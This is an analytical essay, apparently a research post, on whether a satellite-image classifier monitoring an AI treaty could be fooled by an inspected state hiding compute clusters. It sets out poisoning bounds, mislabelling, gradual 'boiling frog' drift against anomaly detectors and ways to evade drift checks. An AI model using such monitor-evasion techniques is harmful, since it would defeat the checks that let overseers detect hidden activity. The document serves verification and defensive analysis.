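The attackers in these experiments couldn't see the model's internal numbers or its exact training data, but they had separate data from the same source, and in most tests they knew the model's general design. When they had to use a model of a different design to find vulnerable clusters in CIFAR-10, the rise in error fell to about 16 percentage points, and quadrupling the amount of poisoned data made almost no difference. They seem to have had trouble choosing good targets.

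A government has better information in some ways. It can buy many of the same commercial satellite images as the monitor's operators, and it knows what is inside every building it owns. If inspectors ask to visit particular sites, it may also learn something about what the monitor flags. An international body might have to explain its methods to all its members, including the inspected state, but a foreign intelligence service would not explain its methods.

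The state has to choose its buildings years before it can know which model will classify them, and the operators can replace the model much faster than the state can replace the buildings. On balance, this probably works against the state when it relies on real buildings. It matters less for false labels, because with only two possible labels, "data centre" and "warehouse", the state can pick the wrong one without studying the model.

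### A limit that better algorithms can't remove

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) proved that, for essentially any learning problem of interest, no method can guarantee an error rate below $b/(1-b)$ when an attacker controls a fraction $b$ of the examples. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the right answers and the learner's internal state.

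A simple version of the argument uses two possible worlds. They differ only over one kind of building, which makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the honest examples. In one world these buildings are data centres, and in the other they are warehouses. Honest examples of this kind then make up $(1-b)\varepsilon$ of the training set. The attacker uses its whole share, $b$, on examples of the same kind with the opposite label. If the two amounts are equal,

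$$(1-b)\,\varepsilon = b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

In both worlds, half of these examples are now labelled "data centre" and half "warehouse", so the learner can't distinguish the two worlds. If the buildings look identical, the learner must give them all the same label, and in one of the worlds that label is always wrong.

A state that corrupted all of its 20,000 tiles would control 2% of the training set, and the limit would be 0.02/0.98, or about 2.04%. A monitor could have an average error rate of 2% and still be wrong about every tile from the inspected state, if it was right about the rest of the world. If the state corrupted only the 200 tiles of large buildings, the limit would be about 0.02%, which is enough for the monitor to be wrong about all 200. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the limit applies however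 many examples the learner has, so collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help. The operators would have to reduce the share of the data that is corrupt.

The result limits what anyone can guarantee, but a real government would probably do less damage than an attacker that knows everything. The result also doesn't cover every plan open to a state. A correctly labelled warehouse with more cooling than it needs is not a corrupt example in Kearns and Li's sense, because the state has changed the country itself and the monitor has learned about it accurately.

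They also proved that, for some simple kinds of rule, a learner can tolerate more corruption with both positive and negative examples than with only one kind. This puts an anomaly detector at a disadvantage, because it learns only from normal examples.

### Why builders would want local data

The operators could avoid much of this by leaving the inspected state's data out of training, but models tend to do worse in places missing from their training data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that must work in unfamiliar conditions, includes a task based on the Functional Map of the World dataset. The model must sort satellite images into 62 categories of land or building use, and its score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. The dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

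*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) trained models on this task with 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. The models generally did worst on Africa. Africa had the second-fewest training examples, but the models usually did better on Oceania, which had even fewer, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. These results are five years old, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

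More recently, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) compared individual countries in *OT on the Map*, using 152,196 images from 25 countries in the same collection. For each pair of countries, they trained one model on images from the first and another on images from the second, tested both on images from the second, and calculated how much accuracy the foreign model lost relative to the local one. If the local model were right 80% of the time and the foreign model 60%, the loss would be 25%. The foreign model was less accurate in most cases. They point out that houses in the United States and Egypt look different from above because architecture, town planning and the environment differ.

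Zhang and colleagues used ResNet50, a fairly old image classifier first trained on ordinary photographs. A larger model first trained on satellite images of the whole world might lose less accuracy when moved between countries. But its training data would then have included images of the inspected state from the start, even if nobody had labelled them.

None of these tests measured performance on data centres alone. A monitor that had learned to look for outdoor substations could easily miss data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where the substations are indoors, and a local warehouse with an unfamiliar roof could cause a false alarm. Local data are even harder to avoid in the nuclear proposal by Morić and Korda. A monitor that counts Russian bombers needs pictures of Russian aircraft, and Russia decides where to park them.

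### Would training the monitor elsewhere solve the problem?

Operators who accepted some loss of accuracy could still choose their foreign data well. Zhang and colleagues developed a measure of how different two places are, partly to predict where a model will do badly. One version of the measure needs no images from the country in question. It uses GeoCLIP, a model that turns a latitude and longitude into a numerical description of the place. On the satellite task, models tended to lose more accuracy when this measure showed a greater difference, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 in magnitude (1 would be a perfect ordering). Across their tests, distance on a map predicted the loss less well.

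They then used the measure to choose training data, adding one country at a time so that the combined set came as close as possible to the target. Models trained on these selections did significantly better in the new country. A verification body could use the same method to find stand-ins for an inspected state without accepting any labels from it. The body would still have to check who controls the data in the stand-in countries, since some might be the state's allies.

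This would prevent the state from mislabelling its own buildings in the training set, but the state would still have some influence. The operators would have to decide what score should trigger an alarm, and they could hardly do that without running the monitor on the country it is meant to watch. If it flagged hundreds of over-equipped warehouses and inspectors found nothing in the first thirty, the operators would be under pressure to raise the threshold. A higher threshold would help hide the covert cluster, even though the warehouses were never in the training data.

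The state could also exploit gaps in the monitor's training data, which requires no poisoning. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so a government could estimate how poorly a model trained on other countries would perform on its territory. It could then design the covert cluster to look as little as possible like a foreign data centre.

A better compromise would be to keep the local images but refuse the local labels. In the million-tile example, the images that matter most are only 200 of 20,000. So few images are easy to corrupt, but a few foreign analysts could also examine every one by hand, and the operators could compare versions of the monitor trained with and without them. The analysts would find the false labels whenever the image or other independent evidence showed what the building was. But they would have no reason to relabel a real warehouse with a real refrigeration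 plant.

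## What follows from having almost no known covert clusters to learn from?

Analysts can correct a false label only if they can tell what a building really is, and they have almost no known covert clusters to compare it with. Strictly speaking, no covert cluster can exist yet, because no treaty limiting AI development is in force. The closest cases involve American export controls, which require firms to have a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China.

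### What examples exist

Ordinary data centres are plentiful. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large or very large data centres in China in 2023, along with 60 "intelligent computing centres" and 14 national supercomputing centres. A classifier could learn from these sites what a Chinese data centre looks like when nobody is hiding it.

Smuggling cases are another possible source of training data. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that the owner of a computer company shipped servers through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork.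 The indictment cites bank records, emails and a packing list for 27 servers. Such evidence could help a language model learn to spot suspicious shipping records, but it doesn't provide the images a classifier would need to learn what a hidden data hall looks like.

A few reports do name a place. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 39 data centre projects that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved in late 2024. Bloomberg found from investment approvals, tenders and company filings that companies hoped to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang. It is doubtful that the chips ever arrived, since American officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China.

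In February 2026, an American official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that these were "likely clustered" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official wouldn't say how the government knew and that DeepSeek did not respond. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre that DeepSeek is openly building in the region with Chinese chips, but this may be a different site.

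The best-documented site is in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, another Bloomberg story, reports that one company had pledged a rack of Blackwell chips at a large data centre as security for a loan. Bloomberg entered the serial number from the loan documents into a public warranty database, which identified the hardware model. But only the origin of some of the data centre's contents was hidden. Local media had already described the site, and its owners were not disguising it.

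There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a large AI cluster in a disguised building, though intelligence agencies may know of some. The image classifier therefore probably has no real examples to learn from. The calculations below assume ten, which is generous.

### The cases that come to light

These discoveries depended little on how the buildings looked from above. They came from a borrower's loan filings and companies' public requests for tenders. In another case, the evidence was in the AI models. A model's adjustable numbers start training at random values, and the chips that generate those values leave slight patterns in them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found that six models from four Chinese companies had patterns matching those of Blackwell chips. It estimated that training each model took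 roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months, but it could not establish where the chips were.

A government that needed no loan and kept its models secret would leave neither kind of evidence. The official who spoke to Reuters also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Known cases are therefore a biased sample, because the best-hidden clusters are the most likely to be missing.

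The bias can make a monitor seem much better than it is. Suppose there are 20 covert clusters, 10 run carelessly and 10 run carefully, and investigators discover nine of the careless ones and one of the careful ones. Suppose the monitor's recall is 95% for careless clusters and 20% for careful ones, because the habits that expose a cluster to investigators also make it easier for the monitor to detect.

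| | Careless clusters | Careful clusters | Monitor's average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 9 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Still hidden | 1 | 9 | 27.5% |

The operators can test only on the discovered clusters, so they would report a recall of nearly 90%, but recall on the clusters they still need to find would be less than 30%. These figures are invented, and the gap would shrink if the mistakes that expose a cluster were unrelated to its appearance. This would be the case if, for example, a state that submitted a careless loan application were no more likely to be careless about the roof. But a state that takes care over its paperwork probably takes care over its cooling plant too.

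### What ten successes would prove

Even an unbiased sample of ten would be a weak test. If the monitor's true recall is $r$ and the cases are independent, it flags all ten with probability $r^{10}$. To find the lowest recall that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

$$r^{10} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74.$$

A monitor that finds all ten cases has shown, at 95% confidence, only that its recall exceeds about 74%. If it misses one, that lower bound drops to about 61%. The number of cases needed rises quickly as the standard becomes stricter.

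| Known cases, all flagged | Recall shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 22% |
| 5 | Above 55% |
| 10 | Above 74% |
| 29 | Above 90% |
| 59 | Above 95% |

The operators would also want some of these cases for training, and a case used for training can't also be a fair test. If they split the ten evenly, a perfect score on the five test cases would show only that recall exceeds 55%. They could instead train the monitor ten times, each time leaving out a different case and testing on it. This uses the examples more efficiently but doesn't add new ones. If several of the ten had the same builder, the set would amount to fewer than ten independent cases.

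The same arithmetic applies to the test of chip patterns. Unemployment Labs checked its method on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and it was right every time. That is good evidence, and it implies an accuracy above about 88%, but only for developers willing to name their chips. A developer who wanted to hide its chips might have altered the patterns.

The recall a monitor needs is partly a political question. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that technical evidence limits the plausible answers but that governments decide how much risk to accept. He recommends that they agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating a test should cover and publish confidence intervals with the results. With only ten test cases, the interval would be wide enough for a treaty's supporters and opponents to draw opposite conclusions.

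### One label in ten

With so few known covert clusters, the label on each one matters a great deal. One wrong label is 10% of a class of ten covert clusters, but only 0.01% of a class of 10,000 lawful buildings.

Developers often give a rare class extra weight in the training error, which can increase the effect of a false example in that class. They do this because a classifier trained on 10 covert clusters and 10,000 lawful buildings could label everything lawful and still be right 99.9% of the time. If they balance the two classes exactly, each covert example counts as much as 1,000 lawful buildings. Someone who got a single false example into the covert class would then affect the training error about as much as someone who mislabelled 1,000 warehouses.

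An inspected state could try to plant a false example by letting foreign intelligence services "discover" a guarded building with unusual equipment that was never a cluster. The monitor might then learn to look for the wrong features. The state could also offer an innocent explanation for a real cluster and persuade the monitor's operators to drop it from the list of known clusters. If that was the only underground site on the list, the monitor would have no real example of an underground cluster to learn from.

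Inspections would make such tricks harder, but people have allegedly staged evidence for inspectors already. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment, whose claims remain unproven. The indictment alleges that smugglers sent servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses in Southeast Asia to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Department of Commerce inspection, after using a hair dryer to help move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded this work, but a government could control the cameras and would have more resources than these defendants.

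### A hundred alarms for two clusters

Covert clusters would be rare even if a state broke the agreement on a large scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public information can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched the power of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, they could fill at most ten clusters of 100,000 chips. According to the paper, nobody can completely rule out a hidden cluster of that size, though concealing one would be difficult.

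Suppose a country has 10,000 candidate buildings, and two of them house covert clusters. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average it flags

$$0.90 \times 2 = 1.8 \ \text{covert clusters} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}998 \approx 100 \ \text{lawful sites}.$$

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. At New START's 18 inspections a year, inspectors would need more than five and a half years to visit every flagged site. By then, the covert clusters could have finished many training runs.

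For half the alarms to be real, the operators would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.018%, or one in 5,500. To show at 95% confidence that they had done so, they would have to test about 16,600 lawful buildings without a single false alarm, which is more than the country has. They can still measure false alarms better than recall, because lawful buildings are much easier to find than covert clusters.

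Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem because seismologists could not always distinguish earthquakes from underground tests. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two countries never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

A second check could shorten the list considerably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to check whether well-resourced governments are complying with a treaty. A 2025 version suggests that infrared images could identify data centres, because constantly running chips may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day. If such a check kept 90% of the real clusters and only 5% of the lawful sites, about 1.6 clusters and five lawful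 sites would remain. Inspectors could visit those within a few months. But the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might mistake a heavily refrigerated warehouse for a cluster.

### Declared sites as the template

An inspected state can exploit the shortage without lying. It could declare 60 AI data centres, invite the monitor's operators to photograph them in every season, and hand over floor plans and electricity records. The operators would welcome these examples because they would outnumber the known covert clusters and be better documented. If the operators added them to ten known covert clusters, the declared sites would make up 86% of the examples the monitor was trained to flag.

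If all 60 clusters have outdoor cooling towers and few warehouses do, the monitor can get most of its training examples right by looking for cooling towers. Learning the subtler signs of a cluster with its cooling plant indoors would then do little to improve its accuracy in training.

The declared sites would also inflate the test results. A monitor that found all 60 declared sites but only four of the ten covert clusters would have an overall recall of 64 out of 70, or 91%. Operators can avoid this by reporting recall separately for covert clusters, if they have enough of them to test on.

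A state would struggle to make hundreds of existing data centres look alike, especially when many companies own them. The plan is more practical if the treaty covers only the largest clusters, because these are few and governments are often involved in building them. According to RCR Wireless, about 70% of the computing power in the projects that Bloomberg examined was in one compound backed by the Xinjiang government. Thousands of satellite images of that compound would still show a single design.

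### Can other examples fill the gap?

Operators could learn from data centres abroad, where more of the labels are reliable. The Federation of American Scientists drew its list of visual features mostly from very large American sites run by leading AI developers. It warns that small and medium-sized data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities and show few of these features. Such buildings may matter most, because Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to spread a training run over several sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. Foreign examples also come from owners who wanted a convenient building, so they can't show what an owner would change to deceive a satellite.

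Computer-generated images could show those changes. An artist or a program could put a data hall inside a warehouse shell, move the generators indoors, and render the result under thousands of combinations of weather, season and camera angle. The monitor's operators would control every label, and the inspected state would have no part in making the images.

But ten thousand pictures of twelve designs show only twelve ways to hide a cluster. If the state thought of a thirteenth, a high score on the simulated images would be weak evidence that the monitor could find it. Also, if all the covert clusters in the training set are computer-generated and all the warehouses are photographs, the monitor may learn to recognise computer graphics instead of clusters. The operators could reduce this risk by simulating lawful buildings too, but they would still have no real covert clusters on which to test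 the monitor.

Covert data centres could take many forms. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could support training with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, though only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect such a site during construction, but it would be much harder to find afterwards. A data centre in a mine or an excavated cavity would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass the work off as mining or civil engineering. A library of simulated warehouses would not include underwater or underground sites. It also would not help with finding a cluster in a concealed room at a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues would address that possibility by having inspectors check the building's design.

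Inspectors could also stage sites of their own. One team would disguise a building in a friendly country, and the monitor's operators would try to find it without being told where it was. Staged sites have real roofs, heat and shadows, so they avoid the main weakness of simulated images, but they cost far more. Unemployment Labs uses a price of about $70,000 per Blackwell chip, which would put the chips for a 1,000-chip cluster at $70 million. Electric heaters could replace the chips, since a satellite detects only the building and its heat. Even so, the operators would need to find 59 out of 59 staged sites to show a recall above 95%, and the result would apply only to the tricks that the first team had tried.

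Staged sites in the inspected state would give more realistic results, but they would require that state's cooperation. The state would have strong reason to withhold its best concealment methods.

The longer experience with hidden nuclear facilities offers evidence of how unevenly detection can work, though it doesn't provide images of data centres. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) discusses an extensive study of sampling air, water and soil over wide areas to find undeclared nuclear work. The study concluded that plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel would be easier to detect than most other facilities, and that plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges would be the hardest, but these conclusions depended heavily on assumptions that needed further testing. If detection varies this much, an average rate for hidden nuclear facilities would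 be a poor guide to centrifuge plants, and a rate for hidden data centres could be just as poor a guide to underground ones. Data centres may also be harder to detect than nuclear plants, because a nuclear plant can release distinctive substances, whereas the heat from a data hall is much like the heat from any other industry.

Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret buildings, partly because of difficulties like these, but they still recommend doing both.

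### Learning only what is normal

Operators could get around the shortage of known covert clusters by using an anomaly detector, which learns only what is normal. The 10,000 candidate buildings would then be plenty to learn from. A cluster in a disused mine might stand out because of its traffic or power supply, even if nobody had thought to simulate a cluster there.

Testing would remain as hard as before, because measuring recall still requires real covert clusters. A country that was building quickly would probably also trigger many false alarms. The 39 projects approved in Xinjiang and Qinghai in a single quarter would all have looked unusual compared with images from a few years earlier, whatever chips their owners meant to install.

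The detector would also depend more heavily on the inspected state. The German Federal Foreign Office describes a similar dependence in nuclear monitoring, where tracing a suspicious gas to its source often requires data on what declared plants normally release. Reprocessing spent fuel releases the gas krypton-85, and daily or hourly figures for it would help, but the plants' operators have been reluctant to provide them. An AI monitor's operators could build their baseline from photographs taken without permission, but these would almost entirely show warehouses, factories and power lines that the inspected state can influence.

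## Can a state slowly change what the monitor treats as normal?

A baseline built from photographs of warehouses and power lines goes out of date as firms adopt new roofs, new cooling equipment and new kinds of factory. More lawful sites then look abnormal, and the operators have to retrain the monitor to keep false alarms down. Industrial plants have the same problem with the anomaly detectors that guard them against cyber attacks. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a test plant whose signals drifted so far between two sets of recordings that a detector trained on the older set was useless.

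Drift is change over time in the data a model receives, and it is usually unintended. But a monitor that learns from new data will adapt to deliberate drift as readily as to natural drift, because the images don't show why a country looks different from last year.

The operators need a rule for which new data the monitor learns from. An obvious rule is to use only data that raised no alarm, since otherwise the monitor would learn to accept the violations it had just caught. The inspected state can get around this rule by building something slightly unusual, but not unusual enough to raise an alarm. After the next retraining, the monitor treats slightly more as normal, and the state can build something a little more unusual.

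### How far each new point moves the average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can shift what one of the simplest anomaly detectors treats as normal. The detector represents each observation as a list of numbers, or a point in space. For a treaty monitor, the numbers might be the size of a building's grid connection, the number of cooling units on its roof and the number of lorries that visit each day. The detector treats a new point as normal if it falls inside a ball of fixed radius $r$ around the average of the past points. If the point falls outside the ball, the detector flags it and doesn't learn from it. If it falls inside, it joins the data, and the centre of the ball moves slightly towards it.

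Suppose the covert cluster would appear as a point 3 radii from the centre of the ball. The detector will accept it once the centre is within 1 radius of it, so the state has to move the centre by 2 radii. It does this most efficiently by putting each new point at the edge of the ball, 1 radius from the current centre, on the straight line towards the covert cluster.

How far a point moves the centre depends on how much other data the detector holds. If it started with $n$ points and never discards any, the $k$-th steered point is one of $n+k$, so it moves the average by $1/(n+k)$ of a radius. After $i$ steered points, the total shift $D_i$, measured in radii, is

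$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

Each step is smaller than the one before, because the pile of old data keeps growing. Turning the formula round gives the number of points the state needs for a shift of $D$:

$$i \;\ge\; n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 2$, that is about 6,390 points, so a state that could add 500 a year would need about 13 years. Nelson and Joseph had already reached this result in 2006, as Kloft and Laskov acknowledge, and it looked reassuring.

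But a detector that never forgets is slow to adjust to honest change, which was the reason for retraining it. Operators would more likely use a retraining window, a fixed stretch of past data that moves forward with each update. In Kloft and Laskov's basic version, the detector always holds $n$ points, and each new one replaces a point at the current average. Every steered point then moves the centre by $1/n$ of a radius, and the steps never get smaller:

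$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

For a shift of 2, the state now needs only 2,000 points, or four years' worth.

The advantage of full memory depends heavily on how far away the covert cluster is.

| Distance of the covert cluster from the centre | Shift needed | Points needed, full memory | Points needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 radii | 0.2 | 220 | 200 |
| 1.5 radii | 0.5 | 650 | 500 |
| 2 radii | 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
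| 3 radii | 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 4 radii | 3 | 19,090 | 3,000 |

Keeping all the data hardly slows the state down if the cluster is only slightly abnormal. At 500 points a year, the state would need about five months either way. It would therefore probably disguise the cluster well enough to bring it near the boundary, then use drift to cover the remaining distance.

Kloft and Laskov also tried a more sophisticated rule for discarding old data, in which each new point replaces the old point most similar to it. This should keep the data varied and make them harder to shift in one direction. In simulations with 100 training points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of steered points. When each point consisted of many numbers, as a description of a satellite image would, the centre moved even faster than in the basic version.

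### When other people build things too

So far, the state has supplied every new point. Now suppose it supplies only a fraction $v$, and the rest come from people who build as they always have. The average of those other points is still the original centre.

With a fixed window, each steered point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. Each ordinary point pulls it back by $D/n$, where $D$ is how far it has already moved. The pull gets stronger as the centre moves away, until the two balance:

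$$v = (1-v)\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The expected shift levels off there, however long the campaign lasts. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than full memory provides, which a patient enough attacker can overcome. The last column below applies their formula to the example, with 500 new points a year from all builders together.

| Share of new points that the state steers | Shift levels off at | Time to move the centre 2 radii |
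|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 radii | Never |
| 50% | 1 radius | Never |
| 67% | 2 radii | Approaches it without getting there |
| 75% | 3 radii | About 9 years |
| 90% | 9 radii | About 5 years |
| 100% | No limit | 4 years |

The state therefore has to steer more than two thirds of the new data to hide a cluster 3 radii out. Its local share is close to 100% for satellite images, but influencing a building boom doesn't give it control over most of the buildings. Private firms build most warehouses in most countries, and they won't install a substation they don't need unless someone pays for it. A government that steered one new building in five could move the centre by a quarter of a radius at most.

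The state could shift a worldwide baseline far less. If it supplied 2% of the points, as in the earlier example of a million image tiles, the shift would stop at about 0.02 radii. But a worldwide baseline would also have to include whatever is normal in any country, so it would be poor at detecting what is unusual in a particular one.

### What the model leaves out

The model omits an important obstacle to the attack, which is that the monitor's operators could hardly miss its effects. Once the centre has moved 2 radii, the new ball no longer overlaps the old one, so the monitor would accept the covert cluster and flag every ordinary warehouse in the country.

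The formula for partial control assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the ordinary points. In practice the detector would start rejecting some of them, and rejected points no longer pull the centre back, so the drift would speed up. If the operators ignored the resulting alarms, the state might need to control less than two thirds of the data.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to stop learning and return to a safe earlier state whenever the share of innocent points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The expected shift then can't exceed

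$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, which was found workable on web traffic, a state that steered a fifth of the data could move the centre by about 0.256 radii instead of 0.25. A treaty body would have difficulty knowing which points are innocent. It would see alarms increase, but it might need inspections to establish that they were false.

Real anomaly detectors can also recognise several kinds of normal at once, which would help the state. Bhargava, in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, estimated how many poisoned examples an attacker needs against three widely used methods. Two of them judge a point partly by how crowded its neighbourhood is. Suppose that such a detector accepts any building within a quarter of a radius of an established group of five. The state could lay a trail of groups from the edge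 of normal towards the covert cluster, a quarter of a radius apart. To reach a cluster 3 radii out, it would need seven groups, or 35 buildings, regardless of how many others the country had. Ordinary warehouses would stay normal throughout, so no flood of alarms would give the plan away. (These numbers are only illustrative, and a detector that demanded larger groups or closer neighbours would be harder to lead astray.)

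How often the monitor retrains also matters. Kloft and Laskov's detector updates after every point, whereas a treaty body might retrain once a year. The state would then have to place all 500 of a year's points at an edge that stays fixed until the next retraining. If the monitor keeps all its data, this lengthens the campaign from 13 years to 17. If it keeps only a 1,000-point window and drops the oldest data first, the campaign still takes four years. The oldest points are the ones nearest the original centre, and losing them makes up for the slower updates.

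The attacker in the model knows the detector's exact state at every step. A government wouldn't know that about a monitor run by a foreign intelligence service, so it would have to keep its new buildings well inside the suspected boundary, which slows the shift. If each steered point lies halfway to the boundary, shifting a monitor with a fixed window takes eight years instead of four, and shifting one with full memory takes about 107 years instead of 13.

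### Web traffic and the boiling frog

The formulas work well on the kind of data Kloft and Laskov had in mind. They recorded ten days of requests to web servers at a German research institute and tried to make the detector accept 20 kinds of real attack software. The formulas predicted that an attacker would need to supply 15.2% of the traffic to get the hardest of these accepted. In a simulation, the attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

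The attacks were much closer to normal than the covert cluster in the example. They lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the ball, so the attacker needed only about 5 to 15% of the traffic. When the attacker controlled all the traffic, it needed to add steered points equal to between 2% and 35% of the original training set. In the model, the feasibility of deliberate drift depends most on how far a disguised data hall would lie from a country's other large buildings, which nobody has measured. The state would have to steer about 17% of new construction if the hall lay 0.2 radii outside the ball, and 67% if it lay 2 radii outside.

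Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a different detector on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It treated traffic that fitted four such patterns as normal and flagged the rest. In their scenario, an attacker controlled one hub and wanted to flood a route through the network without setting off an alarm. The attacker first sent junk traffic along that route in uneven bursts, so that large swings there would become one of the normal patterns.

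On clean data the detector missed 4% of floods. After one week in which junk added 4% to the traffic on the route, it missed twice as many, and with 10% added it missed 24%. The group called the slower version of the attack "Boiling Frog", after the frog that stays in the pot while the water heats up. After the attacker had increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods. Giving the detector more patterns did not protect it. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), the fuller account of this work, reports that a moderately longer campaign needs much less junk.

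A state could also widen the range of readings that the monitor treats as normal, whereas Kloft and Laskov's attacker moves the centre of that range. Kloft and Laskov ruled out widening by fixing the radius, and they warn that attackers could also poison a radius that adjusted itself. Widening might be cheaper for a government than moving the centre. A warehouse that occasionally draws 40 megawatts costs much less to run than one that draws 40 megawatts all year, and a monitor trained on enough of these swings might start to classify a high reading as normal.

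The detector collected a lot of data in those three weeks, taking 2,016 measurements of each link every week. A satellite that photographed a site weekly would need almost 39 years to take 2,016 images. The number of retraining rounds is therefore probably a better guide than the number of weeks to how long a state would need. If a treaty monitor is retrained once a year, three rounds take three years.

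### Two results from industrial plants

Industrial plants are closer to the treaty case than web traffic, which is easy to fake, because their detectors monitor physical processes in which one measurement constrains another. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied detectors based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar readings well but unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong.

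The attacker in Kravchik and Shabtai's study could falsify sensor readings and knew everything about the detector, including when it would next be retrained. For example, the attacker might want to report that a full water tank was nearly empty, so that the plant would keep pumping until the tank overflowed. It started with readings that were slightly false but raised no alarm, waited for the detector to learn them, and then made the next readings a little more false. The researchers wrote two programs to choose the false readings. One moved them in steps from normal towards the planned attack. The other worked backwards through the training process to calculate which change would help the attacker most.

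On artificial data, the method worked only for a few types and sizes of attack. On recordings from a water-treatment test plant, it failed to hide any of the ten attacks tested. The paper concluded that detectors of this kind were harder to poison than those that classify images or look for malicious software.

Within a year, Kravchik and colleagues reported instead that poisoning worked on both real industrial data and artificial data. Their attacker wasn't noticeably stronger. It had the same knowledge and used the same two kinds of program against the same kind of detector. The most likely explanation is that poisoning works for some planned attacks and detector settings but not others, as the artificial data had already suggested. If so, the results are compatible, but neither shows how often a government would succeed.

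In both studies, the false readings had to pass as normal, and the retrained detector had to keep accepting genuine readings. A campaign could easily meet the first condition and fail the second. An inspected state would face the same two conditions, which is why the flood of alarms about ordinary warehouses is such a problem for it.

A plant's sensor readings can also be checked against one another. If more water flows into a tank than out, the level has to rise, so a false level reading will be inconsistent with the flow through the pumps. A treaty monitor could make similar checks by combining power records, thermal images and counts of cooling units. The state could not make a 100-megawatt load look normal for warehouses by adjusting the utility's figures alone. It would also have to produce the heat and install the cooling units, at many sites over the same years. But the state can change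 the facilities themselves, while the industrial attacker had to work through a few corrupted sensors.

### When humans check whatever has drifted

The operators could also have people inspect anything that differs from past data before the monitor learns from it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested a defence of this type against malicious software. A classifier labelled files as malicious or harmless, and a second model, the drift detector, picked out the 500 files that least resembled its training data for people to inspect. An attack had to get past both models. The 500 files were about 8% of the new files in one collection and 12% in the other.

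The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used clean-label poisoning. It added harmless, correctly labelled files that carried a hidden pattern, then put the same pattern on malicious files. Adding more poisoned files generally helps an attacker fool a classifier alone, but Yang and colleagues found that it could weaken the attack when the classifier was paired with a drift detector. One of the detectors had to compress every file and reconstruct it accurately. When it had to tell many poisoned files apart, it ran out of room near the centre of the harmless group and moved them further out, where any file carrying the pattern looked unusual again.

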